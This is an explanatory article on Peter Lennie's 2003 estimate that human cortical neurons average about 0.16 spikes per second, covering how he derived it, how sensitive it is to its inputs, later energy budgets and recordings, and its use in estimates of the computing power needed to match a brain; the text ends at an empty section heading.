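# Peter Lennie's 2003 estimate of the energy cost of cortical activity and its use in brain-compute forecasts

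## What a nerve impulse costs and why AI forecasters care

The human cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, contains about 19 billion nerve cells, and its energy supply limits how often they can signal. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that limit at an average of 0.16 electrical impulses per cell per second, or roughly one every six seconds. Some cells fire far faster for short periods, so at any moment most of the others must be nearly silent. Lennie concluded that possibly fewer than 1% of the cortex's nerve cells can be strongly active at once.

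Lennie was writing for neuroscientists about how the cortex encodes information. AI forecasters later used his estimate of the average firing rate to work out how much computing power would match a human brain. One way to do this is to count the signals that pass between brain cells each second, which requires a firing rate. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) made such an estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which was trying to judge when AI systems would be able to do what people do.

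A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It receives signals from other cells through branching dendrites and sends its own along a long thin fibre called the axon. The signal on the axon is a spike, or action potential, which is a swing in the voltage across the cell's membrane that lasts about a millisecond. Spikes are all much the same size, so a neuron conveys information mostly through when and how often it fires. Neuroscientists give the firing rate in hertz (Hz), or spikes per second. Branches of the axon meet other neurons at synapses, where a spike can release a chemical called a neurotransmitter. This chemical shifts the voltage of the receiving neuron and makes it more or less likely to fire. A typical cortical neuron receives on the order of 10,000 synapses, according to Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*.

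### Where the energy goes

The electrical currents in a neuron need no energy as they flow, but the cell uses energy afterwards to move the ions back. It keeps sodium scarce inside and potassium plentiful, so when channels in the membrane open, the ions run down their gradients unaided, much as a charged battery discharges. A protein in the membrane, the sodium-potassium pump, then returns them, breaking down one molecule of ATP for every three sodium ions it expels. Cells break down ATP for energy, so it is a convenient unit for measuring how much they use. Lennie took the energy used in each step from a rodent study, Attwell and Laughlin's *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), and scaled it to human cells.

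Much of the energy a spike uses is spent along the axon. Sodium must enter to change the membrane's voltage, and the minimum charge it must carry is the voltage change multiplied by the membrane's capacitance, which grows with surface area. Laughlin and Sejnowski cite 4 kilometres of axon in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that holds 100,000 neurons, so each neuron has about 40 millimetres, with an average diameter of 0.3 micrometres. With textbook values for capacitance (1 microfarad per square centimetre) and the voltage change (100 millivolts), a single spike needs at least 235 million sodium ions. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied this minimum by four, because potassium starts to flow out while sodium is still flowing in, and the two currents partly cancel. Each ATP molecule provides the energy to pump out three sodium ions, so the axon alone needs about 310 million ATP molecules per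 spike. The spike also spreads into the cell body and dendrites, which adds a smaller amount.

When the spike reaches the axon's endings, calcium enters and causes vesicles, small packets of transmitter, to empty into the gap between the cells. The transmitter in the cortex is mostly glutamate. The neuron then expels the calcium and rebuilds the vesicle, while a neighbouring support cell, an astrocyte, takes up the glutamate and converts it for reuse. Lennie, following the rodent figures, estimated that all of this uses 23,000 ATP molecules per vesicle.

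The receiving side uses more energy. Glutamate opens channels in the next neuron, sodium flows in, and the pump must remove it. The charge Lennie assumed for one such event corresponds to about 420,000 sodium ions. Pumping them out takes about 140,000 ATP molecules, six times as many as releasing and recycling the transmitter. One spike sets off thousands of these events, and would set off more if synapses didn't fail to release transmitter at least half the time. Laughlin and Sejnowski report that these failures halve the energy consumption of grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies, dendrites and synapses.

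A silent neuron uses energy as well. Sodium leaks in through its membrane, so the pump has to keep running to hold the resting potential, the voltage the cell maintains between signals. Glia, the brain's support cells, also have resting potentials to maintain. Cells need further energy for upkeep unrelated to signalling, such as replacing proteins and transporting material along the axon. Deep anaesthesia, which blocks signalling, cuts the brain's energy use by about half, and Laughlin and Sejnowski attribute the remaining half to resting potentials and upkeep. Inferring a firing rate from an energy supply therefore requires an accurate estimate of this baseline energy use, because only the rest is available for spikes.

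### The rodent energy budget

Attwell and Laughlin built their energy budget from published measurements of the anatomy and electrical behaviour of rodent neurons. They worked out how many ions cross the membrane in each process, converted the ion counts into ATP and added up the results. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, restate the main assumptions. One is that every neuron fires at an average of 4 Hz. Another is that every neuron releases glutamate, a simplification they defend on the ground that about 90% of cortical cells and synapses do. The fourfold multiplier for sodium entry comes from the squid giant axon, and later measurements in mammals reduced it sharply.

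On these assumptions, action potentials account for 47% of the energy that rodent grey matter spends on signalling, and the effects of glutamate on receiving neurons account for 34%. Resting potentials take 13%, which covers glia as well as neurons, as the review *Synapses* points out. Glutamate recycling takes 3%, and calcium entry at the axon's endings makes up most of the rest. These percentages exclude general upkeep, which Attwell and Laughlin put at about a quarter of total energy use in rodent grey matter. Estimates of upkeep for the whole brain go as high as half.

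The shares depend heavily on the firing rate of 4 Hz. Lennie gives the ratios between human and rat energy use, which imply that a rat neuron uses about 730 million ATP molecules per spike and about 330 million per second to maintain its resting potential. At 4 Hz, the neuron uses nearly nine times as much energy on spikes as on its resting potential. At 0.16 Hz, it uses almost three times as much on its resting potential as on spikes. Attwell and Laughlin expressed the same dependence in terms of oxygen, with one additional spike per neuron per second raising consumption by 145 millilitres per hour for every 100 grams of grey matter.

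The relation between firing rate and energy use can be solved for either quantity. Attwell and Laughlin assumed a firing rate of 4 Hz and calculated the energy use. Laughlin and Sejnowski started from the measured energy use of rat grey matter and obtained rates of 3 to 5.5 Hz, depending on the cortical area, a range that includes the assumed 4 Hz. Lennie also solved for the rate, but in humans. Human neurons are larger than rat neurons and make more synapses, so each spike uses more energy. Lennie saw no evidence that the basic structure of the neurons differs, so he scaled up the rodent energy figures.

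### How many neurons are active at once

Attwell and Laughlin also used the rodent budget to predict that the brain encodes information with at most 15% of its neurons active at the same time. Their reasoning goes back to a 1996 paper in which William Levy and Robert Baxter weighed the energy a group of neurons uses against the number of different things it can represent. For example, 100 neurons that are each either active or silent can form about 10²⁹ patterns if 50 are active, equivalent to 96 bits of information. If only 10 are active, they can form about 1.7 × 10¹³ patterns, or 44 bits, so a fifth of the activity still conveys nearly half the information.

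Having too few active neurons is also inefficient, because idle neurons need energy too. Suppose, for illustration, that each neuron uses one unit of energy at rest and ten more when active. The code with 50 active neurons then yields 0.16 bits per unit of energy and the code with 10 yields 0.22, but a code with a single active neuron yields only 0.06, because the other 99 still use energy. The most efficient fraction of active neurons depends on how much energy a signal takes compared with a resting cell. Laughlin and Sejnowski give a range of 1% to 16% for the published estimates.

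This 15% is the share of active neurons that lets a given group represent something most efficiently, whereas Lennie's 1% is the share that the energy supply of the whole cortex can sustain. A few percent is well within the efficient range, but Lennie noted that the cortex would not have enough energy if every region had even that many neurons active.

The idea that the brain works with few active neurons predates these budgets. In 1961 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed an "economy of impulses", observing that sensory messages are full of regularities that a good code could exploit to use fewer spikes. In 1972 he suggested that a fairly small number of active "cardinal cells" represent what an animal perceives. Each would be more selective than a neuron in an ordinary distributed code, where many cells help represent each thing, but less selective than a "pontifical" neuron, which represents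 a whole percept by itself.

*Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow, 2001) gave a further reason to expect sparse activity. To learn, an animal has to estimate how often things occur, and if the same neurons respond to many different things, the counts interfere with one another. Barlow was less sure how sparse the activity was. The two optic nerves contain about two million fibres between them, while the primary visual cortex alone has perhaps a billion neurons, and Barlow had once supposed that many of those neurons fire extremely rarely. But by 2001 recordings from unanaesthetised animals had raised estimates of firing rates, and Barlow found no convincing evidence for many almost silent cells. Still, spikes use a lot of energy, which seemed to Barlow to support the case for using few of them.

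Recordings could not easily settle the matter. An electrode in the cortex shows how strongly one neuron responds, which can be as much as 100 spikes per second in monkeys performing a task, but reveals little about how many others are responding at the same moment. The sample is also biased, because experimenters notice the cells that fire and easily miss those that don't. Lennie wrote that most studies of visual cortex probably greatly overrepresent spontaneously active neurons. He also wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated Barlow's proposal, and the new energy figures made it possible to try. Brain scans give the total energy use of the cortex, so if one knows how much energy it uses regardless of spiking and how much each spike adds, one can work out how many spikes the energy supply can support across the whole population, including unrecorded neurons.

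### From spikes to computer operations

Forecasters usually state computing power in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, which is the number of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions that a computer performs each second on numbers stored in a format akin to scientific notation. One can estimate a figure for the brain by multiplying the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second by the number of operations allowed for modelling each arrival. The number of arrivals per second is the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate. In a shorter account of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and a rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz, which gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals per second, and allows between 1 and 100 operations for each. An error in the rate changes the result by the same factor.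 With 10¹⁴ synapses, a rate of 0.16 Hz gives 1.6 × 10¹³ arrivals per second, while the 4 Hz of the rodent budget gives 4 × 10¹⁴, twenty-five times as many. The average also has to include silent neurons, because their synapses are part of the count. A rate taken only from the cells that electrodes pick up would overstate the brain's activity and the computing power needed to match it.

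## How Lennie calculated the firing rate and the 1% figure

Lennie calculated the average firing rate by dividing the energy available for spikes in the human cortex by the energy one spike uses and by the number of neurons. He then divided that average by the firing rate of a busy neuron to get the 1% figure.

### The energy one spike uses

A cubic millimetre of human cortex holds about 700 million synapses and 40,000 neurons, so an average neuron makes 17,500 synapses. Lennie assumed that half of them fail when a spike arrives, which leaves 8,750 that release transmitter. The resulting currents in the receiving neurons use roughly 140,000 ATP molecules at each of these synapses, or 1.2 billion per spike.

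Carrying the spike along the axon and into the dendrites takes another 920 million. To calculate this, Lennie had to decide how human neurons differ from rodent ones. Human cortex is thicker and its neurons are further apart, but their cell bodies are no larger, so he concluded that the axons and dendrites are longer but no thicker. He estimated that each neuron has 100 millimetres of axon within the grey matter and 10 millimetres of dendrite, 2.5 times the rodent lengths. He could check the dendrite length against measurements of human pyramidal cells, the main excitatory type. The dendrites at the base of these cells measure 5 to 6 millimetres and make up 55% of the total, which comes to about 10 millimetres. He had indirect evidence for the axon, which uses more than five times as much energy as the dendrites. Axons tend to be thicker in cells with larger bodies, and human cell bodies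 are no larger than rodent ones, which suggests that human axons are no thicker.

Releasing and recycling the transmitter uses another 210 million ATP molecules. The total is about 2.4 billion per spike, 3.3 times the figure for a rat. Currents in the receiving neurons account for 52% of the total and the axon for 33%.

### The energy available

Brain scans show that resting human cortex consumes about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, and Lennie assumed that each glucose molecule yields 30 molecules of ATP. An average cortex has a surface of 190,000 square millimetres and a thickness of 2.5 millimetres, so it weighs about 475 grams. The cortex therefore produces 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute. Divided among 19 billion neurons, that is 3 billion molecules per neuron per second. Even if the cortex spent all its energy on spikes, the average neuron could fire only slightly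 more than once a second.

Most of the cortex's energy goes to things other than spikes. Ouabain, a poison that blocks the sodium-potassium pump, cuts the brain's energy use by about half, so Lennie assigned half of the cortex's supply, 1.7 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute, to the pump. He estimated that maintaining resting potentials takes 860 million ATP molecules per second in each neuron and 310 million in each astrocyte, and the cortex has nearly as many glia as neurons. Together they need 1.3 × 10²¹ molecules per minute, about three-quarters of the pump's share. That leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ per minute for spikes, or about 340 million per neuron per second. The pump uses 2.2 billion molecules for each spike, so the average neuron can fire about 0.16 times per second.

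Lennie divided by 2.2 billion ATP molecules per spike in this last step, although he had just estimated that a spike uses 2.4 billion. The larger figure covers everything a spike sets off. About 9% of it goes to releasing and recycling transmitter, and the remaining 2.2 billion goes to pumping sodium and potassium back across the membrane. Lennie was dividing up only the pump's energy, so 2.2 billion is the right divisor. Release and recycling draw on the other half of the cortex's energy, and at 0.16 Hz they use only about 1% of the cortex's total. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, retraced the calculation in *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) and called the inconsistency a small error. Dividing by 2.4 billion would have given 0.14 Hz. AI Impacts made that division in its main text and got 2.7 billion spikes per second for the whole cortex, but still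 reported 0.16 per neuron.

Lennie's estimated firing rate is far below the 4 Hz in the rodent budget. Human cortex consumes a third as much glucose per gram as rat cortex, but it has fewer neurons per gram, so each human neuron gets nearly as much energy as a rat neuron. However, a human neuron uses 2.6 times as much energy to maintain its resting potential and 3.3 times as much for each spike. Lennie inferred that many fewer neurons are active in human cortex than in rat cortex.

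### How errors in the inputs change the rate

Lennie wrote that no individual source of uncertainty has a large effect on the sustainable rate. In a supplement to the paper he changed the inputs one at a time, with these results:

| Changed input | Average firing rate |
|---|---|
| None (best estimate) | 0.16 Hz |
| 20% of synapses fail, instead of 50% | 0.12 Hz |
| 80% of synapses fail | 0.24 Hz |
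| All axons in the grey matter have an insulating sheath of myelin | 0.18 Hz |
| Half as many neurons per cubic millimetre | 0.23 Hz |
| Axons and dendrites 25% thicker, filling the same volume | 0.26 Hz |
| Pump uses 40% of the cortex's energy, instead of 50% | 0.02 Hz |
| Pump uses 60% | 0.30 Hz |
| Glucose use of 0.60 micromoles per gram per minute, instead of 0.40 | 0.51 Hz |

The last three rows are hard to reconcile with the claim. Varying only the pump's share from 40% to 60% changes the rate by a factor of 15, and Lennie found that range in the literature, so neither end is implausible. The glucose figure of 0.60 is the highest he found.

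These inputs matter so much because the energy for spikes is a small remainder after two large subtractions. With a pump share of 40%, the pump can use 1.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute, and maintaining resting potentials uses about 96% of that. With a share of 38%, nothing would be left for spikes. The energy used per spike has a milder effect because the calculation only divides by it. The thicker fibres raise the rate partly by reducing the energy needed at rest. To fill the same volume, they must be shorter, so they have a fifth less membrane in total and less sodium leaks in.

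The energy needed to maintain resting potentials affects the calculated firing rate just as much. Lennie described this input as "less firm" than others, but the supplement doesn't calculate how an error in it would change the rate. His value assumes that the membrane leaks less than most experiments had found. If resting potentials took 10% more energy than he estimated, the rate would fall to about 0.10 Hz, and if they took 30% more, the cortex would have no energy left for spikes.

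There is also evidence that resting potentials take less energy than Lennie assumed. *Oxygen and glucose consumption related to Na+-K+ transport in canine brain* describes an experiment in which barbiturates stopped the electrical activity of dogs' brains. Of the energy the brains still used, 40% went on returning sodium and potassium that had leaked across membranes. If a silenced brain uses about half the normal amount of energy, that is 20% of normal consumption, compared with Lennie's 38%. Replacing his 38% with 20% and leaving the rest of his calculation unchanged gives a firing rate of about 0.41 Hz. Dog neurons may leak at a different rate from human ones, and barbiturates may do more than stop spikes, so 0.41 Hz is no better founded than 0.16 Hz, and both are compatible with what was known about the inputs.

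Lennie's claim is easier to defend if "large" means large enough to make the cortex very active. No single change in the table raises the average rate to 1 Hz. Lennie got only 0.94 Hz when he combined five changes that all favour a higher rate: three-quarters of synapses failing, a quarter of axons myelinated, fibres 25% thicker, glucose use of 0.50 and a pump share of 60%. AI Impacts made a similar point with a cruder test, finding that even if the brain used essentially all its energy for signalling, the estimate would be too low by only a factor of about eight. The calculation is therefore fairly good evidence that human cortical neurons average no more than about one spike per second, provided the estimated energy per spike is roughly right, but it is much weaker evidence for 0.16 Hz in particular.

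### From an average rate to a share of active neurons

If all active neurons fire at the same rate and the rest are silent, the active share is the average rate divided by the active neurons' rate. Lennie used 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 Hz, as an example of a strong signal. Dividing the average rate of 0.16 Hz by 50 Hz gives 0.0032, or about 1 neuron in 312. In a cortex of 19 billion neurons, about 60 million could be strongly active at once.

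The percentage depends on where one sets the threshold. At 100 Hz, which monkeys' neurons can briefly reach, the energy would support only 1 neuron in 625. At 16 Hz it would support 1%, and at 5 Hz about 3%. The percentage also depends on the average firing rate. If the average were 0.94 Hz, 1 neuron in 53, or nearly 2%, could fire at 50 Hz. Lennie wrote "possibly to fewer than 1%", and the "possibly" is needed because his best estimate is well below 1% and his extreme case is above it.

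The calculation assumes that all the other neurons are silent, which Lennie acknowledged is generous. Neurons in sensory cortex often fire a little even when they have no apparent part in a task, leaving less energy for strongly active neurons. If the others averaged just 0.1 Hz, they would consume most of the budget, and the share that could fire at 50 Hz would drop from 1 in 312 to about 1 in 830. However, the budget limits average activity over minutes, so a burst lasting a fraction of a second could exceed it if quieter moments followed.

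Popular accounts soon dropped these conditions. In *10% Myth, 1% Fact?* (2003), the science writer Carl Zimmer gave the estimate as "around one percent" and warned readers against making a new myth of it. But in *You’re a Dim Bulb* (2006), Zimmer wrote that the cortex has only enough energy to power 1% of its neurons at any time. Nautilus' *Here’s Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* (2015) likewise gives the limit as "no more than 1 percent", without qualification. In the video lesson *What percentage of your brain do you use?* (2014), which has had more than four million plays, the neurologist Richard Cytowic confused the energy limit with the range in which a code is most efficient, 1% to 16% of cells, and called that range "the energy limit". Researchers have also stated the figure without its qualifications. In *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026), Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert put Lennie's limit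 at "well under 1%", which matches the best estimate but leaves out the extreme case.

### What a fixed energy supply implies for the whole cortex

Lennie estimated that the cortex accounts for 44% of the brain's energy use, and the brain for 20% of the body's. He used these shares to show how quickly higher firing rates become unsustainable. At an average of 1.8 Hz, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 Hz it would use more than the whole body. Replacing his best estimates with the assumptions behind the 0.94 Hz figure raises the 1.8 Hz threshold only to 3.1 Hz.

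Single regions can exceed the average for a while, and Lennie used visual cortex to estimate by how much. Its glucose use rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to viewing a flickering pattern. If the neurons there are silent in the dark, he calculated, the increase supports an average of 0.80 Hz, enough for 1 in 63 to fire at 50 Hz. But they may not be silent, since Lennie and colleagues had recorded from 230 neurons in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised macaques and found an average of 3 Hz under uniform light. If that were the true resting rate, the region would already be using much more energy on spikes, so a 50% rise would be a larger amount. It would support another 2 Hz, enough for a further 1 neuron in 25 to fire at 50 Hz.

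Lennie thought 1 in 63 more likely because recordings are biased towards active cells. His own energy estimates support that choice, since a resting average of 3 Hz would require more than three times the energy use measured in scans of resting cortex. He added that sensory cortex appears to be among the regions that use the most energy, so other regions probably never have a larger share of their neurons active.

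The brain's total energy use hardly changes with ordinary mental activity, although it falls in sleep. Lennie reasoned that the cortex must therefore move energy to wherever a task needs it. Levy and Baxter's analysis, applied to his estimates of energy use in human neurons, implies that activity is most efficient when about 3% of neurons are active. If 3% of the neurons in each working region were strongly active, only about a tenth of the cortex could work at once. Lennie thought this limit gave a physiological reason for attention, which psychologists had long regarded as an adaptation to the brain's limited capacity. He also suggested that the amount of active cortex could measure how difficult a person's combined tasks are. He wrote that the scarcity of spikes does not imply that people can do only one thing at a time. Cytowic, by contrast, tells viewers of his lesson that they lack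 the energy to do two things at once.

Lennie gave the same explanation for the brain's local control of blood flow. When neurons in one area become more active, more blood flows there, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the change. If the cortex had energy to spare everywhere, it would have less need for such fine control.

Later work complicates the link between energy and attention. In *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception*, Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell (2008) used recordings from monkeys to estimate how much a cortical area's energy use changes when an animal perceives a feature in a stimulus, compared with a similar stimulus in which it can't. They concluded that the change is less than 6%, which fMRI may fail to detect. For example, neurons in a motion-sensitive area fire at about 20 Hz when the animal views dots moving at random. When 14% of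 the dots move together, just enough for the animal to detect their direction reliably, the average rises only to 21.4 Hz, because neurons tuned to the opposite direction fire less. The average rate rose by less than 1% in a touch task and fell by 8% in a hearing task.

The stimulus has a much larger effect. The same motion-sensitive neurons fire at about 8 Hz in darkness, so the random dots more than double their rate before the animal perceives any direction. These rates come from cells that electrodes picked up and are far above any average Lennie's budget allows, but this sampling bias affects the comparison between conditions less than the rates themselves. The comparison suggests that the brain would save little energy by failing to notice one feature of a scene. If attention exists partly to save energy, it would have to do so by damping the response to whole stimuli.

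## How the estimate compares with later energy budgets and recordings

Since 2003, neuroscientists have remeasured several of the quantities in Lennie's calculation. Some of the new values raise the estimated firing rate and others lower it. They also affect the highest average rate that the energy supply could support, which is 1.25 Hz on Lennie's figures (3.0 billion ATP molecules per neuron per second, divided by 2.4 billion per spike). This upper limit is more robust than the best estimate of 0.16 Hz because it doesn't require subtracting the energy used for resting potentials and upkeep.

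### The energy cost of a spike

Lennie adopted the rodent budget's fourfold multiplier for sodium entry, which was based on the squid axon. In 2009 Alle, Roth and Geiger found that axons in the rat hippocampus are much more efficient. Sodium entry there is only about 1.3 times the theoretical minimum, so a spike uses about a third of the energy previously assumed (Akst, *Neurons don't waste energy*). In the same year, Carter and Bean measured a ratio of 1.24 in cortical pyramidal neurons. Temperature seems to explain part of the difference from squid. *Temperature-fastened sodium inactivation accounts for energy efficient cortical action potentials* (Yu, 2012) used simulations and experiments to show that warmth makes sodium channels close sooner, so the inward sodium current overlaps less with the outward potassium current.

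Howarth and colleagues applied the ratio of 1.24 to the rodent budget. This cut the energy for action potentials by 69% and total signalling energy by 32%. Action potentials fell to 21% of signalling energy, and currents in the receiving neurons rose to 50%, becoming the largest item.

The same correction changes Lennie's result less, because he had already estimated that the receiving neurons use more energy than conduction does. Conducting a spike through a human neuron would take about 290 million ATP molecules instead of 920 million. The pump would then use about 1.6 billion molecules per spike instead of 2.2 billion, and the average rate would rise from 0.16 to 0.22 Hz. Even if conduction took no energy, the rate would be only 0.27 Hz.

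Other measurements suggest that conducting spikes takes more energy than the original budget allowed. In *State and location dependence of action potential metabolic cost*, Hallermann, De Kock and colleagues (2012) found that spikes spreading back into the dendrites of rat cortical pyramidal neurons used sodium efficiently, but starting a spike and sending it down the axon did not. The extra sodium helps the axon conduct reliably at high frequencies.

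The team also simulated neurons from layer 5 of the cortex with complete axons and dendrites. Restoring the ion gradients after one spike took 480 to 800 million ATP molecules, depending on the cell type, according to BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements. The figure was 384 million in the 2001 rodent budget, with the fourfold multiplier. If conduction in human neurons takes more energy in the same proportion, Lennie's rate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 Hz. Layer 5 contains some of the largest cells in the cortex, so these figures may be too high for an average neuron. Still, a spike can take a lot of energy even when little more sodium enters than the minimum required, if the cell has a lot of membrane to charge.

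Lennie assumed that synapses fail to release transmitter for 50% of spikes, which may also have led him to underestimate their energy use. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* criticises both his estimate and the rodent budget for setting the probability of release too low. Lennie noted that fewer than 20% of synapses fail when spikes are infrequent. This should apply to most synapses if the cortex is as quiet as he concluded, although failures may be more common when spikes arrive in bursts. A review of human neurons, *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*, describes a high probability of release as a feature of human cortical signalling.

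Two further uncertainties could also mean that signalling uses more energy than estimated. Human neurons have a lower membrane resistance than rat neurons, so the synaptic current that Lennie assumed would change their voltage less. If human synapses produce voltage changes as large as those in rats, more sodium must enter and the pump must do more work. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* suggests that budgets also underestimate the energy needed to recycle vesicles, because blocking ATP production in experiments made nerve endings much worse at retrieving used vesicles. Recycling affects the ceiling more than the 0.16 Hz figure, since Lennie divided up only the pump's energy.

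The following table applies the main corrections to Lennie's calculation and leaves his other inputs unchanged:

| Change to the energy cost of a spike | Average firing rate | Ceiling if all energy went to spikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 Hz | 1.25 Hz |
| Sodium entry 1.24 times the minimum, instead of 4 | 0.22 Hz | 1.7 Hz |
| Conduction as expensive as in the simulated layer 5 neurons | 0.11–0.14 Hz | 0.9–1.1 Hz |
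| 20% of synapses fail, instead of 50% | 0.12 Hz | 0.9 Hz |
| Sodium entry 1.24 times the minimum and 20% of synapses fail | 0.15 Hz | 1.1 Hz |

Later values put the energy used for conduction lower than Lennie did, and the reliability of synapses higher. These two changes almost cancel, so replacing both of his values barely changes his result.

All these corrections keep Lennie's assumption that a human neuron works like a rat neuron with longer fibres and more synapses. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared glucose use with neuron counts in six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%, which is in line with Lennie's figures but contradicts the usual view that each neuron uses more glucose in larger brains.

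The estimated firing rate depends heavily on how much more energy a human neuron is assumed to need than a rat neuron. If human neurons needed no more energy than rat neurons for spikes and resting potentials, the energy supply Lennie estimated would support a firing rate of about 1.3 Hz. That is an extreme case, because human neurons make more synapses. Even so, the scaling from rats to humans could affect the estimate more than any measurement of sodium entry.

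### The share of energy that goes to spikes

Researchers disagree much more about how the brain divides its energy. Lennie assigned 13% of the cortex's energy to pumping ions after spikes and about 1% to releasing and recycling transmitter. *The restless brain* attributes 60% to 80% of the brain's energy to the glutamate cycling that spikes cause, although it advises caution about the basis for this estimate. Hyder and colleagues found that signalling uses about four times as much energy as other functions, according to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*.

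AI Impacts noticed a similar conflict between Lennie's estimate and earlier figures for mammals, and attributed it to differences between rodent and human brains and to the scaling from one to the other. That explanation is hard to defend, because Hyder and colleagues found much the same division of energy in rats and humans.

Researchers disagree partly because they define signalling differently. The rodent budget counts resting potentials as signalling, and on that definition Lennie's share would be about 52% instead of 14%. This is close to the figure in a later paper. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) estimates that about half of the brain's energy goes directly to information processing. But definitions don't explain the whole gap, because Hyder and colleagues exclude resting activity from their 80%.

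Engl and colleagues also measured how much energy the brain's upkeep processes use, by blocking one process at a time in brain slices from young rats and recording the change in oxygen consumption. Rebuilding the two kinds of protein filament that support the cell's structure accounted for 25% and 22% of the slices' oxygen use, and making lipids for another 18%. Making proteins took little. Percentages from slices of young rat brain do not apply directly to an adult human cortex, but they make it harder to believe that upkeep uses a negligible amount of energy.

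*Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function* (Yu, Herman and colleagues, 2018) provides the most useful later budget for testing Lennie's rate. The team built it from the properties of neurons and glia, using separate data for humans and rats, and checked it against measurements of glucose use and electrical activity. In the resting awake cortex, about 70% of the energy from burning glucose went to signalling and 30% to other functions. They also compared the budget with magnetic resonance measurements that track carbon-13, a form of carbon, through the brain's chemistry. The comparison suggested that excitatory neurons in the awake human cortex signal at about 1.2 Hz, more than seven times Lennie's best estimate.

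Yu and colleagues' rate is only just below Lennie's ceiling, and the two are compatible only if a spike uses less energy than he thought. If signalling received 70% of the energy supply in Lennie's estimate, an average neuron would have 2.1 billion ATP molecules per second for it. At 1.2 Hz, that is about 1.7 billion per spike, compared with his estimate of 2.4 billion. Correcting the sodium multiplier alone reduces his estimate to 1.8 billion, so lower energy use for conduction and a larger share of energy for signalling could together account for nearly all the difference between 0.16 and 1.2 Hz.

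The agreement depends on favourable assumptions. If only 20% of synapses fail, a spike uses about 2.6 billion ATP molecules even with efficient sodium entry, and the same 70% supports an average firing rate of 0.8 Hz. If the 70% also has to cover the energy Lennie assigned to maintaining resting potentials, the average rate could be only about 0.5 Hz, even with efficient spikes and his original failure rate. The 1.2 Hz figure was inferred from metabolism, so it is not an independent count of spikes.

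Yu and colleagues support Lennie's conclusion that human neurons fire less than rat neurons, but they found a smaller difference. Their human rate is about a quarter of the rat rate, while Lennie's 0.16 Hz is one twenty-fifth of the 4 Hz in the rodent budget. Yu and colleagues also estimated that inhibitory neurons and glia together use 15% to 20% of the energy. Lennie treated all neurons as excitatory, but this simplification matters little. He calculated that the average rate would rise only to 0.17 Hz if a spike in a stellate cell, the main non-pyramidal type, used half as much energy as one in a pyramidal cell.

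In their updated rodent budget, Howarth and colleagues kept the assumed firing rate of 4 Hz and calculated a total energy use of 27.2 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute if upkeep takes a quarter of the energy, or 40.7 if it takes half. Measurements in different areas of rat cortex range from 33 to 50. Solving for the firing rate from those measurements gives about 3 to 8 Hz. The method therefore produces a plausible rate for rats, but it cannot determine that rate to within a factor of two without a better estimate of upkeep.

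For the average human rate to exceed 1.25 Hz, Lennie must have overestimated the energy per spike or underestimated the supply. Several ordinary errors could raise this ceiling. Correcting for efficient sodium entry raises it to 1.7 Hz, and using the highest glucose figure he found, without the sodium correction, would raise it to 1.9 Hz. The actual average must be below these ceilings because the cortex also needs energy for resting potentials and upkeep. To average 4 Hz on 70% of Lennie's supply, a human neuron could use only about 520 million ATP molecules per spike. A rat neuron uses about 470 million after the sodium correction, so human neurons would have to use almost as little energy per spike as rat neurons despite being larger. An average of around 1 Hz would require much less error in Lennie's figures.

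Mental effort would add little to the average firing rate. *The restless brain* reports that such effort often increases energy use by less than 5% of the resting level. At Lennie's cost per spike, 5% would support only about another 0.06 Hz.

### Why recordings show higher rates

Recorded firing rates are usually higher than the human energy budgets allow. The macaque visual neurons that Lennie and colleagues recorded averaged 3 Hz. Howarth and colleagues cite an experiment in which neurons in the rat barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, averaged 3.8 Hz during sleep and 7.8 Hz when the animal ran through a textured environment. Rats can sustain higher rates than humans, so these recordings do not contradict a low human rate. The macaque figure is stronger evidence against a low human rate, although monkey cortex also uses about 1.5 times as much glucose per gram as human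 cortex.

Electrodes are biased towards active cells, which could explain much of the gap. They can miss neurons that fire slowly as well as silent ones. A neuron that fires at 0.01 Hz produces six spikes in ten minutes, which may be too few for researchers to recognise it as a separate cell. Experimenters add to the bias when they move an electrode until they find a responsive neuron.

To see how strong the bias would have to be, suppose that the recorded macaque neurons represent all the active cells and that every other neuron is silent. If the active cells average 3 Hz, about 19 in 20 neurons must be silent to give an overall average of 0.16 Hz, compared with 3 in 5 for Yu and colleagues' 1.2 Hz. The higher estimate therefore requires a much less extreme bias, though neither fraction of silent neurons is a measurement.

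Newer recording methods reduce the problem but do not remove it. Probes with hundreds of contacts record many neurons at once, so the experimenter no longer selects cells one by one, but the probes still miss cells that never fire. In whole-cell recording, researchers attach a glass pipette directly to a neuron and can find it whether or not it is active, but they can sample relatively few cells this way.

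Lennie could also point to a 2000 study that did not rely on an energy budget. Heeger and colleagues compared brain imaging with recorded spikes and likewise concluded that only a small fraction of neurons in visual cortex are active at any one time.

### What counts as an active neuron

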